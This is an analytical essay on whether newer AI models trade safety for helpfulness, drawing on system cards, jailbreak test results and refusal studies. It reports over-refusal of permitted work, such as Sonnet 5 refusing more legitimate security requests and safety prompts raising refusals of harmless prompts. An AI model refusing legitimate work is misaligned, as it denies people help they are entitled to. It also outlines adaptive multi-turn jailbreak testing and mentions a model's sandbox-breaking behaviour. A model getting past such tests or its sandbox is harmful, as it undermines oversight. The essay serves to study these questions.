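System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often compare a model with its predecessors on the same tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows something like a trade-off. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The tests were run without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, so the result probably reflects the model itself.

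Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in its products.

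*Section 8*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of benign requests about child safety, down from 0.67% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's safety results in this area were comparable to those of earlier models.

| Model and comparison | Tests | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, against Sonnet 4.6 | Cybersecurity in Claude Code | Refused more | Refused much more reliably |
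| Opus 5, against recent models | Single requests | Among the lowest refusal rates | Harmless replies stayed high |
| Opus 5.5, against the other models tested | Security tasks as an agent | Helped most often | Refused least often |
| Mythos Preview, against Opus 4.6 | Child safety | Refusal fell from 0.67% to 0.04% | About the same |
| GPT-6 Astra, against GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Difficult examples from real use | More helpful | Handled more safely |

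The first and third rows fit the trade-off, and the others count against it. Both rows that fit come from security work, where many requests are dual-use and a trade-off seems most likely, but two comparisons can't establish a pattern.

Single requests may also be too easy to reveal a trade-off. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless replies to 97.27% of harmful requests and Opus 4.1 to 98.76%. When so few replies are harmful, a small loss of safety is hard to detect. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also varied by subject, which an average over all subjects can hide. The newer model did slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it responded more safely about biological weapons but less safely about surveillance and influence operations.

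### Resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against the concern that a model that refuses less might be easier to jailbreak, even if it handles plain requests well.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate that gap. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used attacker models instructed to get past GPT models. It says lower scores for the two earlier models are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in a test where unfamiliar attackers adapted over several turns and a defence counted as successful only if the model withstood every attempt.

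OpenAI credits much of this to new robustness training. The results show that a model can become more helpful on legitimate requests and harder to jailbreak at the same time. But the training on legitimate requests could still have made the model easier to jailbreak, if the robustness training more than offset that effect.

### Models that are more permissive in one field

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos for approved organisations working in areas such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards around Fable. Comparing them can't show whether training a model to comply in one field makes it comply in others, because removing the safeguards changes which requests get through without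 changing the model's weights.

The figures reported for Fable 5.2 also describe its classifiers, not how often the model itself refuses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

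But the model did change between versions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, thezvi notes "noticeable slippage" on some measures of harmlessness but suspects that the scoring rubric is often wrong. Linking that slippage to the fall in blocked requests would require evidence that the same change caused both.

OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes as able to find and exploit security flaws. If OpenAI trained it to answer more cybersecurity requests, its refusal rate in unrelated fields would directly measure how far the effect of that training spreads. None of the sources cited here reports that rate. The closest evidence comes from Mushtaq and colleagues, who trained small open models to stop refusing cybersecurity requests and found that this affected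 some other topics much more than others.

### What else changes between releases

A system prompt can change how often a model refuses toxic and harmless prompts without any change to its weights. When Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be helpful and safe, all of them refused more prompts of both kinds, but the tradeoff was much worse for some models than for others. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

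Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rarely over-refused but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on its website. Testing these models on the website would therefore give different results from testing them without that prompt.

More capable models may also understand requests better, which could reduce both errors without any change in the safety data. New safety data can also reduce both errors. For Astra, OpenAI says it changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, and added the robustness training.

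OpenAI also changes its policies, graders and data sets over time, and it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable as a result. Even a fixed test can favour a newer model. OpenAI built its set of difficult prompts from cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. If two equally safe models each failed on their own random 10% of prompts, a test made up only of the older model's failures would give it a score of zero and the newer one a score of about 90%. The real bias is surely smaller, since models fail on many of the same prompts and OpenAI's set draws on several models, but it still favours the newer model.

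### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A developer could isolate the effect with the matched control suggested earlier, a second copy of the same checkpoint trained on requests it already answered. Both copies would need the same refusals of harmful requests, if any, in their training data. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

Both copies would then need to be tested with the same system prompt and graders, and without external classifiers. The tests should cover new borderline requests, harmful requests in both the trained field and unrelated fields, and attackers that adapt to each copy separately. A fixed set of jailbreaks found on one copy would make the other look safer by comparison.

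The number of test prompts matters more than it might seem. If training raised harmful replies from 1% to 1.5%, a standard calculation gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

prompts per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both copies could reduce that number. On a set of 600, such as OR-Bench's toxic prompts, the expected difference is only three replies.

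Two published experiments come fairly close to this design. OpenAI's safe-completion study compared two closely matched models, but it varied how they learned to reply, not whether they trained on borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues varied the borderline examples and report that adding them did not make models easier to jailbreak with any of the attacks they tried. However, these were base models, which had no existing refusal behavior to weaken.

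According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse more conservatively for users whom the company flags as potentially high risk. Running the same tests at the default and more conservative settings would show how over-refusal and harmful compliance change together in a model with the same weights. This would measure the effect of the setting, not of training on borderline requests, but it would remove most of the differences that make successive releases hard to compare.
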